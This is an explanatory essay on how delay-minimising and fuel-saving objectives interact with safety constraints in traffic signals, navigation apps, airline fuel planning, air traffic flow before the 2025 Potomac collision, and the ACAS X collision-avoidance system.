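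*Estimating safety effects of adaptive signal control technology* (2018), by Khattak and colleagues, applied this method to two American systems, Surtrac and InSync. Total crashes were 0.87 times the expected number, and crashes that killed or injured someone were 0.64 times the expected number. Surtrac's pilot in Pittsburgh cut waiting by 40%, as Mirjalili notes, so large reductions in delay came without an obvious increase in crashes. CMF Clearinghouse's *Install adaptive traffic signal control*, an entry in a federal database of such estimates, gives the 0.87 figure a standard error of 0.058 and a rating of three stars. The true reduction in total crashes could therefore plausibly be between 2% and 24%.

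Other results are less favourable for serious crashes. At 47 urban and suburban junctions in Virginia, total crashes fell to 17% below the expected number, but fatal and injury crashes did not change significantly. The data covered 235 site-years before the new signals and only 66 after, so there was little chance of detecting a change in rare events. Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, describe the earlier research as mixed and often weak, with small samples and poor designs.

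It also isn't clear why crashes fall. If fewer stops were the reason, rear-end crashes should make up a smaller share of the total. Khattak and colleagues did find a smaller share, but the change was not statistically significant. Even when total crashes fall, pedestrian crashes can rise at a junction where most crashes involve only vehicles.

A city may have little financial reason to investigate further. An FHWA evaluation estimated benefits of about 66 times the cost if adaptive signals reduced crashes by 13.3%, as they had in its Virginia analysis. Even if the signals had no effect on safety, the worst outcome observed, saving drivers time would still justify the purchase, with benefits of about 25 times the cost.

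### Optimising near misses

A controller could optimise a *surrogate safety measure*, which is closer to safety than delay is. Such a measure counts near misses or conflicts as a stand-in for crashes. One common measure is *time to collision*, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind one travelling at 5, has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Analysts record a conflict when the time to collision drops below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds.

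A controller designed only to minimise conflicts can do so by holding every light at red. The designer therefore has to decide how much delay is equivalent to one conflict. Suppose one plan produces 40 conflicts an hour and an average delay of 8 seconds for 1,300 vehicles, and another produces 30 conflicts and an average delay of 10 seconds. The second plan adds 2,600 seconds of total delay and prevents ten conflicts, so the controller will select it only if the designer counts each conflict as more than 260 seconds of delay.

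The number of conflicts is still a proxy for harm. Two cars that nearly touch in a slow queue may count the same as a lorry turning across a cyclist, and a conflict with a pedestrian counts only if the sensors track the pedestrian. A controller trained to reduce the count might remove the harmless conflicts because they are the easiest to prevent.

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) are developing InfraShield, a system that would use the same information in a more targeted way. It will use cameras and radar to predict individual collisions and warn the people involved, and in an emergency it could change the signals to give them more time to clear the junction. The team aims to reduce collisions by 10% to 25%, according to UCLA's *Stopping road collisions before they happen* (December 2026). The engineers will test the system on a closed course first and have no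 results from public roads yet.

### Limits beneath the optimiser

Most of the protection at a signalled junction comes from constraints. The optimiser proposes timings, and a separate controller in a roadside cabinet applies fixed limits before it changes the lights. In RHODES, an American system that minimises vehicle delay, the controller ignores any request to cut a green below its minimum or to serve two conflicting directions. If RHODES fails altogether, the controller returns to its ordinary timings.

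A superseded edition of FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* explains how engineers set minimum and maximum green times. The minimum, typically 7 to 15 seconds on a main urban road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour or less, gives drivers time to react and avoids a sudden return to red that could cause rear-end crashes. The maximum limits how long one direction can stay green while others wait.

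The yellow light gives an approaching driver time either to stop or to reach the junction. On a level road its length is *t* + *v*/(2*a*), where *t* is reaction time, *v* is speed and *a* is the braking rate. At 30 miles per hour (44 feet per second), with a reaction time of one second and a braking rate of 10 feet per second squared, the yellow lasts 3.2 seconds. An optional red clearance interval then keeps the next direction at red while the last vehicle leaves the junction. A 20-foot car crossing a 70-foot junction at that speed needs another 2 seconds to clear it.

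The evidence that the extra red improves safety is mixed. FHWA cites studies that found far fewer right-angle crashes after engineers added it, but a long-term study in Minnesota found a reduction in crashes that lasted only about a year.

Pedestrians get a walk signal, normally of at least 7 seconds, and then a clearance time equal to the crossing distance divided by an assumed walking speed. At the 4 feet per second that American guidance recommended when FHWA wrote the manual, the clearance time for a 60-foot road is 15 seconds. A person who steps off at the last moment of the walk signal and walks at 2.5 feet per second will still be 10 feet from the far kerb when the cross traffic gets a green, even with another 5 seconds of yellow and red clearance. Assuming 3 feet per second would give a clearance time of 20 seconds, and FHWA notes that some agencies assume 3 to 3.5 feet per second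 where many older people or children cross. Although the optimiser cannot shorten the clearance time, it also cannot correct a wrong assumption about walking speed.

Traffic signals usually have a hardware monitor, separate from the control software, that checks which lamps are actually lit. If it detects green lights for conflicting directions, it switches the junction to flashing signals. Mirjalili warns that an attacker could make two directions move at unsafe times, and describes an experiment in which researchers showed they could freeze real traffic lights or change their timing. A working monitor should stop conflicting greens, whether a fault or an attacker causes them, but it would not stop an attacker from leaving one road on red.

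None of these devices makes a driver stop at a red light, or makes a turning driver give way to someone on the crossing. They also depend on detecting who is there. On many American main roads the lights stay green until a detector on the side road registers a vehicle, so a cyclist whom the detector misses may wait until a car pulls up behind. A broken detector usually calls for green continuously, so its direction gets the maximum green in every cycle. SCATS can fall back on stored timings when its computers or detectors fail. The Beijing News' *"AI Traffic Police" Go to Work* (2026) argues that Beijing's new signals need a plan for people to take over during such failures.

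### Navigation apps and the 2017 wildfires

Navigation apps also minimise delay, but by rerouting drivers instead of changing lights. An app estimates the travel time on each stretch of road and recommends the fastest route. If motorway traffic is moving at 20 kilometres per hour, 10 kilometres take half an hour. A 12-kilometre detour at 60 kilometres per hour takes 12 minutes, so the app recommends it without accounting for why that road is empty.

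In December 2017, as wildfires burned around Los Angeles, the Los Angeles Times reported that the city's police had asked drivers to avoid navigation apps because the apps were directing people to open streets in neighbourhoods that were on fire. The warning is good evidence that police considered the routes dangerous, but it does not show how many drivers followed them or whether anyone was harmed as a result.

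Unlike most omitted variables, a fire can make a dangerous road look better on the proxy. When an evacuation empties the streets, the expected journey time falls and the app becomes more likely to send drivers there. More precise speed data would not solve this. The app has to treat a closure as a constraint that removes the road from the map, however fast the road looks.

Waze, a navigation app that Google owns, accepts closure reports from public authorities and drivers. Since 2020 Google Maps has shown the boundaries of large wildfires in the United States and warned drivers who approach one. These measures help only if the app receives the report or the fire boundary before the driver reaches the turning.

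## Fuel saving as a target in flight operations

Airlines also look for quick and cheap routes, but an aircraft that runs short of fuel cannot stop where it is, as a car can. Extra fuel gives a crew time to wait for a storm to pass, try a second landing or reach another airport. An objective that counts fuel only as a cost leaves out the value of that time.

### How the fuel load is built up

European rules require flights to carry fuel for several purposes, and FlyMag's *One Shot To Land* explains the main ones. The table shows the amounts for an imaginary two-hour flight by a Boeing 737-800 that burns 2,400 kg an hour on average.

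| Layer | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Running the engines on the ground before take-off | 200 kg |
| Trip | Flying to the destination and landing | 4,800 kg |
| Contingency | Unexpected winds, detours and short waits, typically 5% of trip fuel | 240 kg |
| Alternate | Flying to a named second airport after a missed landing | 1,200 kg |
| Final reserve | 30 minutes of circling at 1,500 feet | 1,100 kg |
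| *Required load* | | *7,540 kg* |
| Extra | Whatever the captain adds for weather or queues | 600 kg |
| *Total* | | *8,140 kg* |

A circling aircraft of this type burns about 37 kg of fuel a minute. If the flight has gone to plan, the contingency fuel lets it wait six or seven minutes at the destination, and the captain's extra fuel adds about 15 minutes. After that, the crew normally has to leave for the alternate, because waiting longer would use the fuel needed to get there.

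Carrying extra fuel increases fuel burn, even if the extra is never needed. In level flight, the engines must produce thrust equal to the aircraft's weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, which is about 17 for an airliner. If each unit of thrust takes 0.6 units of fuel an hour, every extra kilogram on board adds about 0.035 kg (0.6/17) to the fuel burned each hour. Carrying the captain's 600 kg for two hours therefore burns about 40 kg. An airline with 1,000 such flights a day would burn about 14,600 tonnes of additional fuel a year.

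### How planning software chooses the load

Planning software searches for the route, altitude and speed with the lowest total cost of fuel and time. The airline sets the cost of time relative to fuel, known as the *cost index*. If a minute of flying costs €30 in crew and maintenance and a kilogram of fuel costs €1, it is worth burning up to 30 kg of extra fuel to arrive a minute earlier. The software repeats its calculation several times because carrying more fuel makes the aircraft heavier, which increases the fuel it needs.

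The required fuel layers constrain this search, but the choice of alternate airport affects their size. The alternate that requires the least fuel is usually the nearest, which is also the most likely to share the destination's bad weather.

Airlines can also replace the 5% rule with *statistical contingency fuel*. The airline looks at past flights on the same route with the same aircraft type and subtracts the planned trip fuel from the fuel each flight burned. It then loads enough to cover the excess on a chosen share of those flights, such as 95% or 99%.

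Suppose a ten-hour flight is expected to burn 60,000 kg of fuel, and 95% of past flights burned at most 1,500 kg more than planned. The 5% rule would require 3,000 kg of extra fuel. Loading 1,500 kg instead saves about 440 kg of fuel on each flight. The saving on a two-hour flight is much smaller, partly because European rules also require at least enough extra fuel for five minutes of circling, which is about 180 kg for the 737.

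The method uses real records and can increase the fuel load on routes with frequent delays. But 95% coverage means that one flight in twenty burns more than its contingency fuel, and these flights are not independent, because a thunderstorm over a large airport delays every arrival at once.

### Fuel league tables and flight-efficiency targets

Captains can load more fuel than the software proposes, so an airline that wants to save fuel has to influence its captains. Some airlines rank pilots in league tables by how much extra fuel they load or how much they burn compared with the plan. A captain who adds 600 kg to each of 200 flights burns about 8 tonnes more fuel in total to carry the extra weight. All of that counts against the captain, but an emergency that the extra fuel prevented would not appear in the table.

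A ranking also sets no level at which fuel loads are low enough. Somebody comes last even if everyone loads a sensible amount, and a captain who often flies to crowded or stormy airports may rank badly for good reasons. Comparing captains only on similar routes and in similar weather would be fairer, but the table would still include the cost of extra fuel and not its benefit.

European air traffic control has efficiency targets of its own. One indicator compares the distance aircraft fly with the length of the most direct route, so flying 1,030 km to cover 1,000 km counts as 3% inefficiency. Another is the average delay per flight that controllers impose when the airspace ahead is full, mostly by keeping aircraft on the ground.

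Distance is a rough proxy for fuel. A flight may burn less fuel on a longer route with a tailwind, and the distance indicator counts a detour around a thunderstorm as inefficiency. It also excludes the area within 40 nautical miles of each airport, where aircraft do much of their circling. The delay indicator can work against fuel saving. If controllers release an aircraft on time towards a congested airport, ground delay falls, but the aircraft may spend the same minutes circling.

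Whether these targets have reduced safety is unclear. Shorrock and Licu, who both worked on safety at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, argue in *Target culture* (2013) that numerical targets clearly change behaviour. They concede that they had no data on whether targets in air traffic management change it for the better. One relevant account, in EUROCONTROL's *Goal Conflicts and Trade-offs* (2019), comes from Alex Bristol, chief executive of the Swiss air traffic control company skyguide. When he arrived at the company, Bristol concluded that safety margins at Zurich Airport, though still tolerable, had shrunk too far over several years, largely because reducing noise had taken too much priority. Skyguide and its partners at the airport gave up some capacity to restore the margins.

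### How the final reserve overrides the queue

A crew should land with the final reserve still in the tanks. An aircraft keeps burning fuel while it waits, so no device can enforce this limit the way a roadside controller enforces a minimum green time. Instead, the rules change the aircraft's place in the queue as it approaches the limit.

Pilots call "minimum fuel" when they have committed to one airport and any further delay could make them land with less than the final reserve. The call warns controllers but gives the aircraft no priority. When pilots calculate that they will land with less than the final reserve, they must call "mayday fuel", which declares an emergency. Controllers then put the aircraft first, even if that delays other aircraft, makes them burn more fuel and reduces the number of landings.

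The Aviation Herald's *Thunderstorms in Madrid on Jul 26th 2012* notes that these calls happen regularly around the world after weather delays and diversions, because crews must declare an emergency once they can no longer be sure of landing above the reserve. The calls are therefore not proof of bad planning.

The reserve is a threshold, and it has the same weakness as the thresholds in emergency departments. A 737 crew that expects to land with 1,050 kg of fuel goes ahead of everyone, while one that expects 1,150 kg has no right to priority. An aircraft can therefore lose its options one by one before its fuel gives it any priority.

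### The Valencia diversions of July 2012

On 26 July 2012 storms closed Madrid's airport, and three Ryanair flights from Palma, Stockholm Skavsta and London Stansted diverted to Valencia (Nerja Today, *IAA report supports Ryanair but recommends fuel policy revision*, 2012). The forecast had given a 40% chance of thunderstorms at Madrid (Skift, 2012).

The Irish Aviation Authority (IAA), Ryanair's regulator, found that all three aircraft had left with more fuel than their flight plans required. They then spent a long time circling south-west of Madrid before diverting. The Irish Times' *Ryanair 'had enough fuel' for diversions* quotes the IAA's finding that the crews declared emergencies when they calculated that they would land at Valencia with less than the final reserve. The crews' calculations were predictions, so the finding doesn't establish how much fuel each aircraft had left at touchdown.

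The override worked, since the crews declared emergencies when the rules required it and all three aircraft landed. But the planned fuel loads were too small to preserve the reserve in weather that was forecast as fairly likely.

The IAA did not find the fuel loads at fault, but it advised Ryanair to review its fuel policy and give crews new guidance for busy airports in poor weather. Spain's accident investigators, the CIAIAC, were more critical. They covered the diversions in their report on an earlier Ryanair flight, which abandoned two landings at Alicante in May 2010 because of *wind shear*, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. The aircraft, with 176 people on board, diverted to Valencia, where the crew called a mayday on final approach because fuel was so low, according to AIN (2013).

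The CIAIAC criticised Ryanair's fuel policy but found no breach of the rules. According to Travel Weekly, it concluded that the airline's practice of flying with minimal fuel "leaves none for contingencies below the legal minimums". It added that the practice saves money, that other airlines were copying it, and that airports could therefore face several fuel emergencies at once. It asked European authorities to revise their guidance on reserves.

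Simultaneous emergencies weaken the override because only one aircraft can go first. If three aircraft declare emergencies together and the runway can take one landing every three minutes, the last waits six minutes and burns about 220 kg of fuel, a fifth of a 737's final reserve. An airline that saves fuel on each flight has little reason to count this risk, since it depends on how much fuel every other flight is carrying.

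Ryanair (2012) replied that fuel emergencies were not unusual. The airline listed cases at Aer Lingus, Virgin Atlantic and Air France, and cited a British figure of 28 fuel emergencies in two years. It also claimed that other airlines' aircraft had made emergency landings at Valencia that night. Spain's airport operator, Aena, denied this, according to a newspaper report copied into the pilots' forum thread *4 Ryanair aircraft declare fuel emergency at same time*.

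The dispute makes some of the other evidence hard to use. Unions accused Ryanair of pressing crews to consider factors other than safety, but industry sources told The Irish Times that much of the concern came from the airline's quarrel with Spanish authorities and unions. The Sunday Times apologised in *Ryanair* (2013) for reporting that a leaked Spanish document recorded 1,201 safety breaches by the airline, because no such document existed.

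### The landing at Manchester in October 2025

On 3 October 2025, during Storm Amy, a Ryanair flight from Pisa to Glasgow Prestwick landed at Manchester with 363 kg of fuel, below its final reserve of 1,101 kg. The Boeing 737-800 belonged to Ryanair's subsidiary Malta Air and carried 171 passengers and six crew. No one was hurt.

The crew had prepared for trouble by taking 11,500 kg of fuel, more than the flight plan called for (Williams, 2026, *Three landing attempts in the storm, then the mayday*). They had also chosen Manchester instead of Glasgow as their alternate because Manchester's forecast was better.

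*Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel after three go-arounds* (Haynes, 2026) reports the findings of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The crew abandoned their first approach to Prestwick at about 264 feet after a wind-shear warning. They circled until another 737 had landed, then tried again and got a second warning at about 50 feet. They asked to divert to Manchester, as they had told controllers they would, but Manchester refused.

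Glasgow also had wind shear, so the crew went to Edinburgh, where they got a third warning at 745 feet. They climbed away with 2,164 kg of fuel, nearly twice the final reserve. They estimated they would reach Manchester with 500 to 700 kg, while the flight computer predicted 300 kg. The commander called "mayday fuel" and flew directly to Manchester.

The aircraft landed with enough fuel for about nine more minutes of flight, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Nel serbatoio c'era carburante solo per altri 3 minuti di volo* (2026). The fuel would have lasted only three minutes at the rate the engines had burned it during the earlier escapes from wind shear, about 120 kg a minute. The AAIB thought it unlikely that the aircraft could have abandoned the Manchester landing and tried again.

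The constraint failed badly as a limit on fuel at landing, because the aircraft arrived with a third of its reserve, but the override took effect once the crew called the mayday. Keeping to the limit might have been more dangerous than breaking it. Another attempt at Edinburgh could have left the reserve intact if it succeeded, but the crew feared that if they got a fourth wind-shear warning, they would have too little fuel to go around again. The commander considered Manchester the safest option. Investigators noted that nobody had considered a closer airport, such as Newcastle, on the way south.

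Haynes reports no finding that Ryanair's fuel policy was at fault. *Ryanair landete mit nur noch 363 Kilogramm Treibstoff an Ausweichflughafen* (Haße, 2026) reports that the AAIB located the problem at Manchester Airport. The airport had already taken 19 diverted flights that day, and its procedures let its own airfield control accept more whenever there was room on the ground. Airfield control instead told air traffic control that the *handling agent*, the company that services aircraft on the ground, could not take the flight. The AAIB could not establish how that decision came about but found that the airport should have accepted the aircraft. Ryanair said soon after the landing that it had reported the event itself and was cooperating with investigators (AVweb, 2025).

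The refusal was also an allocation decision. The procedure Haynes describes depends on ground capacity, with no mention of the aircraft's fuel. Until the crew declared an emergency, the aircraft had no special claim to a space, even though its options were running out. The detour then used up fuel as the aircraft flew to Edinburgh, made an approach and climbed again.

A Boeing 787 arriving at Manchester from Cancun in high winds had a similar problem in 2023. East Midlands Airport, its alternate, refused it because of limited capacity, according to the AAIB's *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025). The crew went to Birmingham instead, encountered wind shear on the approach and called "mayday fuel" as they climbed away. Controllers then routed the aircraft 25 nautical miles to its second approach, and it landed with 1,250 kg of fuel, over 650 kg below its final reserve, according to *B788, en-route,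 northern UK, 2023*.

Both airports later changed how they decide and communicate their capacity for diversions, and how they prioritise aircraft that have declared an emergency. Manchester reviewed its own procedures after the 2025 landing and confirmed that the airport, not the handling agent, decides whether to accept a diversion.

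## Traffic flow at Washington National before the 2025 collision

Flights compete for the main runway at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport every day. At about 8:48 pm on 29 January 2025, a regional jet arriving from Wichita collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, half a mile from the airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

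The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), traces part of the cause to the ways controllers kept traffic moving. Radar displays and automated alerts helped, but people chose the runway and the order of landing, so the case is about an organisation's objective rather than an autonomous optimiser.

### How controllers spaced the arrivals

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, sets an *airport arrival rate* for each airport, which is the number of landings an hour that the runways and surrounding airspace can handle in given weather. For aircraft landing northwards at Washington National in good weather, the rate was 36 an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

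Most departures share runway 1 with arrivals, so controllers need gaps between landings to let aircraft take off. When the tower needed more room, it asked for at least four nautical miles between arrivals. Potomac TRACON was responsible for providing that gap. This radar facility guides aircraft until they are about five miles from the airport.

Landing 36 aircraft an hour on one runway, four miles apart, requires a speed of 144 knots over the ground. At 130 knots, a plausible speed on final approach, the same gaps allow only 32.5 landings an hour (130/4). To land 36 an hour at speeds below 144 knots, controllers have to accept smaller gaps or send some aircraft to another runway, and at Washington they did both.

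An FAA review scheduled before the accident found that 90% of arrivals had the four-mile gap when Potomac handed them to the tower. Only 60% still had it at the runway, because each aircraft slows to land and the one behind catches up. On the evening of the accident, nine of the 16 arrivals after 8:15 pm had a gap of less than four miles.

Potomac had asked for a lower arrival rate in May 2023, including a cut from 36 to 32 arrivals an hour in good weather. Airlines had replaced small aircraft with larger ones that could not always use the airport's shorter runways, which put more traffic on runway 1. Local managers told investigators that the request went no further because it was "too political". The FAA's review noted that San Diego and Long Beach, which use their runways similarly, accepted 24 arrivals an hour.

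Airline timetables made the peaks worse. The FAA allowed at most 67 scheduled take-offs and landings per clock hour, but airlines often grouped their flights around the boundary between two hours. If 40 flights fall in the last half of one hour and 40 in the first half of the next, 80 flights fall within 60 minutes, even if neither clock hour exceeds the limit. Soper (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that traffic at times reached 80 or more flights an hour.

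A scheduling program called *time-based flow management* could have helped. It gives each aircraft a time to reach a fixed point, so that separate streams merge with suitable gaps. Potomac had had the program for at least ten years and had trained its controllers to use it, but the FAA had never activated it, citing budget constraints and other priorities.

### Why flights moved to the shorter runway

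Controllers made room for departures by asking some arriving crews to land on runway 33, which is shorter and crosses runway 1. If three aircraft are approaching three miles apart and the middle one switches to runway 33, the gap on runway 1 grows to six miles. Slowing an aircraft would also create a gap, but it would delay every aircraft behind it. The tower's operations manager said controllers preferred switching runways because it kept both arrivals and departures moving. About 7% of northbound landings used runway 33.

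On the night of the accident, the crew ahead of the regional jet declined the switch, but the jet's crew accepted it. Traffic was one reason for the offer, but the controller recalled that the wind also favoured runway 33 and that this airline's crews often asked for it.

To reach runway 33, an aircraft leaves the straight approach and turns in from the east side of the river. Helicopters on Route 4, a corridor along the east bank, were limited to 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path. The gap shrank if the helicopter flew farther out over the water.

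### Visual separation

The standard rules for this airspace would have kept the two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Applying them near Route 4 would often have forced controllers to hold helicopters back or make airliners abandon their landings. Controllers used *pilot-applied visual separation* instead. A pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it, and no minimum distance applies. One former manager said the tower relied on this method "99% of the time".

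Visual separation replaced a numerical constraint with one that depended on a pilot watching the right aircraft. That is hard because an aircraft on a collision course stays at the same point in the windscreen, so no movement draws the eye to it. The NTSB cites modelling of two aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight, in which the chance that a pilot has seen the other aircraft reaches 85% only 12 seconds before impact.

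The practice also became looser over time. An Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes reported traffic in sight 15 to 20 seconds before he saw it, because he might otherwise have had to hold. In November 2024, FAA auditors heard tower controllers tell arriving crews that helicopter pilots had them in sight when those pilots had not yet said so. Pilots and controllers both had reason to report sightings early, and for years no incident was serious enough to make them stop.

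About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. It was then 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. The instructor on board the helicopter said they had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, but the NTSB found that he had not positively identified it. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

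### The switch from efficiency to safety

Soper reports that an automated conflict alert went off in the tower 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. He did not issue a *safety alert*, which would have given the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as to turn or climb. The NTSB concluded that a standard alert to either crew could have averted the collision.

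The response may have been weak partly because alerts were so common. The system presents every conflict the same way, however severe, and the NTSB cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. The controller was also busy handling both helicopters and airliners, 12 aircraft in all, about 90 seconds before the collision. The supervisor had enough staff to split the work but saw no need. The controller said he would have asked for a split if he had received two more helicopters, as the Board's chairwoman told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

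In *Co-constructing safety*, Gyles and Bearman (2025) describe efficiency as the usual primary goal of air traffic control, with safety as a constraint. When something threatens safety, controllers have to make safety the primary goal within seconds. To see how controllers do this together, Gyles and Bearman selected the 27 incidents that involved more than one controller from 231 reports from a large air traffic control provider.

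In the study, controllers changed the goal in 27 exchanges. They stated the new priority openly in only one. In 13 they discussed a new plan, and in the other 13 they discussed only an action, so a colleague had to infer that safety now came first. Nearly half of the exchanges fell short of the study's standard for efficiency, which was one exchange followed by one action.

The study covers conversations between controllers in incidents where safety was already at risk, so it cannot show how often the switch fails on an ordinary day. But something similar happened over the Potomac six seconds before impact, when the helicopter's instructor told the pilot to move left and guessed at the reason for the controller's question: "I think that's why he's asking".

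### The probable cause

The NTSB blamed the collision on several failures together, and only some of them concern traffic flow. The table sorts the main ones.

| Factor | NTSB's classification | Connected with traffic flow? |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance on visual separation | Cause | Yes |
| Arrival rate, growing traffic and airline scheduling | Contributing factor | Yes |
| High workload in the tower and no process for assessing risk | Cause | Partly |
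| Helicopter crew's failure to keep clear visually | Cause | Partly |
| Helicopter route close to a runway approach, without regular review | Cause | Not directly |
| Army pilots unaware of altimeter errors | Cause | No |
| Limits of the collision alerts on both aircraft | Contributing factor | No |

The stated probable cause of the collision includes "overreliance on visual separation in order to promote efficient traffic flow". The listed contributing factors include "an unsustainable airport arrival rate", which, along with growing traffic and the airlines' scheduling, regularly strained the tower's staff and "degraded safety over time".

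The other failures would have been dangerous at a quieter airport too. The helicopter was above its 200-foot limit when it and the jet collided at about 278 feet. The Army had not ensured that its pilots knew how inaccurate a working altimeter could be. Because of poor radio reception, the crew did not hear the word "circling", from which they might have understood that the jet was about to turn towards them. When the controller later told them to pass behind the jet, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction.

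A lower arrival rate would probably have meant fewer landings on runway 33 and so fewer chances for this collision, but those landings would still have conflicted with helicopter traffic on Route 4. Closing the route during those landings would have removed the conflict at any arrival rate.

### The close encounters on record

Pilots, controllers and radar had recorded many close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport. Several of the systems that collect these records feed a national programme in which airlines and the FAA share safety data.

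| Record | Period | Encounters | Who held the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA and the shared programme |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 85 | FAA and the shared programme |
| Radar: within 500 feet, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 348 | FAA |
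| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines and the shared programme |
| Mandatory reports by controllers | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA and the shared programme |

The records overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. Many of the encounters in the first row may have been routine, with the helicopter pilot watching the airliner throughout. The 85 closest encounters, about one in every 11,000 commercial take-offs and landings, are harder to dismiss as routine.

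The FAA had the radar data before the accident but did not routinely count close encounters in it. It used one of the two radar systems mainly to assess efficiency. The other automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that these reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so even a very close pass could appear to follow the rules.

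Other organisations had less data. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, had no access to the radar counts. The Army did not take part in the shared programme and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data. A later analysis found that 49% of helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at some point.

Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners issued instructions for evasive manoeuvres 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near Washington National, below the national average of 21.7. This rate was reassuring, but it could not include conflicts on the last part of the approach, where the collision happened, because the equipment gives no such instructions below about 900 feet.

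The tower's controllers understood the danger best. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They could not change the route themselves, and the FAA officials who had that authority were not tracking the risk and did not act on the proposal. The FAA also refused to mark "hot spots" on the helicopter chart, saying that the term applied to movements on the ground.

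### Why aviation counts precursors

A long run without a collision is weak evidence that an airport is safe, just as a long run without a fatal crash is weak evidence that a junction is safe. Washington National handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings without a collision between October 2021 and December 2024, then had one in January 2025. Waiting longer would reduce the uncertainty, but traffic and aircraft types change in the meantime.

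Safety analysts count *precursors*, events that could have led to an accident, much as traffic engineers count near misses at a junction. Chance alone gives a count of 85 a margin of error of about 20%, so a doubling would be obvious within a year or so.

Converting that count into a risk of collision is much harder. If one in 1,000 of those closest encounters ended in a collision, the airport could expect one about every 38 years, but at one in 100 the interval would be less than four years. The count alone doesn't establish the actual rate, though it can show where encounters cluster and whether they are becoming more common.

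Counts of precursor events are also proxies, and staff reports are easier to distort than radar tracks. An FAA safety specialist who waited until retirement to speak to investigators described several occasions when staff had failed to file mandatory reports.

### What the FAA changed

The FAA restricted helicopters around the airport immediately after the accident. On 21 February 2025 it cut the good-weather arrival rate to 30 an hour. At that rate, aircraft flying at 130 knots are an average of 4.3 miles apart even if all of them use runway 1, so the rate now allows for the four-mile gap. In March it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport and barred the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter operations. It later removed the whole route.

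Potomac began limited use of the scheduling program in October 2025, and the FAA expected full use by March 2026. The agency also audited helicopter charts nationwide. In January 2026 it set a deadline of 29 October 2026 for updating the charts and planned to publish stricter rules for helicopter route design in December.

The lower arrival rate was still temporary when the NTSB finished its report. The Board asked the FAA to reassess the rate and to limit flights per half hour instead of per hour, as it already does at New York's LaGuardia. It also asked for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of where encounters happen, so that airlines, the Army and the FAA could work from the same count.

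## ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that scores collisions directly

Since the 1990s, airliners have carried TCAS II (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) as a last defence when controllers and pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart. It instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The FAA has funded a replacement, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X). ACAS X penalises near collisions much more heavily than anything else it scores, whereas a traffic-signal controller that minimises delay leaves crashes out of its objective.

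Both systems assign one aircraft the space above and the other the space below, because two converging aircraft that both climb may still collide. The system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address selects a direction first and sends the other aircraft a message not to climb or not to descend, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review by engineers who include developers of ACAS X.

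### Too many alerts

TCAS II extends each aircraft's path in a straight line and calculates when the two will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both figures are small, it projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then issues the gentlest instruction that gives enough separation. For example, if descending at 1,500 feet a minute gives the necessary 400 feet of separation, it does not instruct the pilot to descend at 2,500. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and their pilots follow its instructions.

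Many safe encounters look dangerous if each aircraft's current path is extended in a straight line. An airliner climbing quickly to an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft appears to be on a collision course until it levels off. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of the TCAS alerts in American monitoring data came during normal operations. About half came when aircraft deliberately passed 500 feet above or below each other in visual conditions.

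Pilots who hear too many needless alerts may stop trusting them. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that some operators turned off TCAS's avoidance instructions during approaches to parallel runways because of frequent alerts. Engineers could not easily fix this by adjusting TCAS, because its many rules affect one another. TCAS version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

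### From costs to a lookup table

ACAS X replaces the rules with a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action leads to possible next situations with known probabilities and may add a penalty. Five quantities describe each situation, or state: the height difference between the aircraft, each aircraft's climb or descent rate, the advisory now in force, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The model includes horizontal movement only through that time, which keeps it small enough to solve, though it may still need 10 million states.

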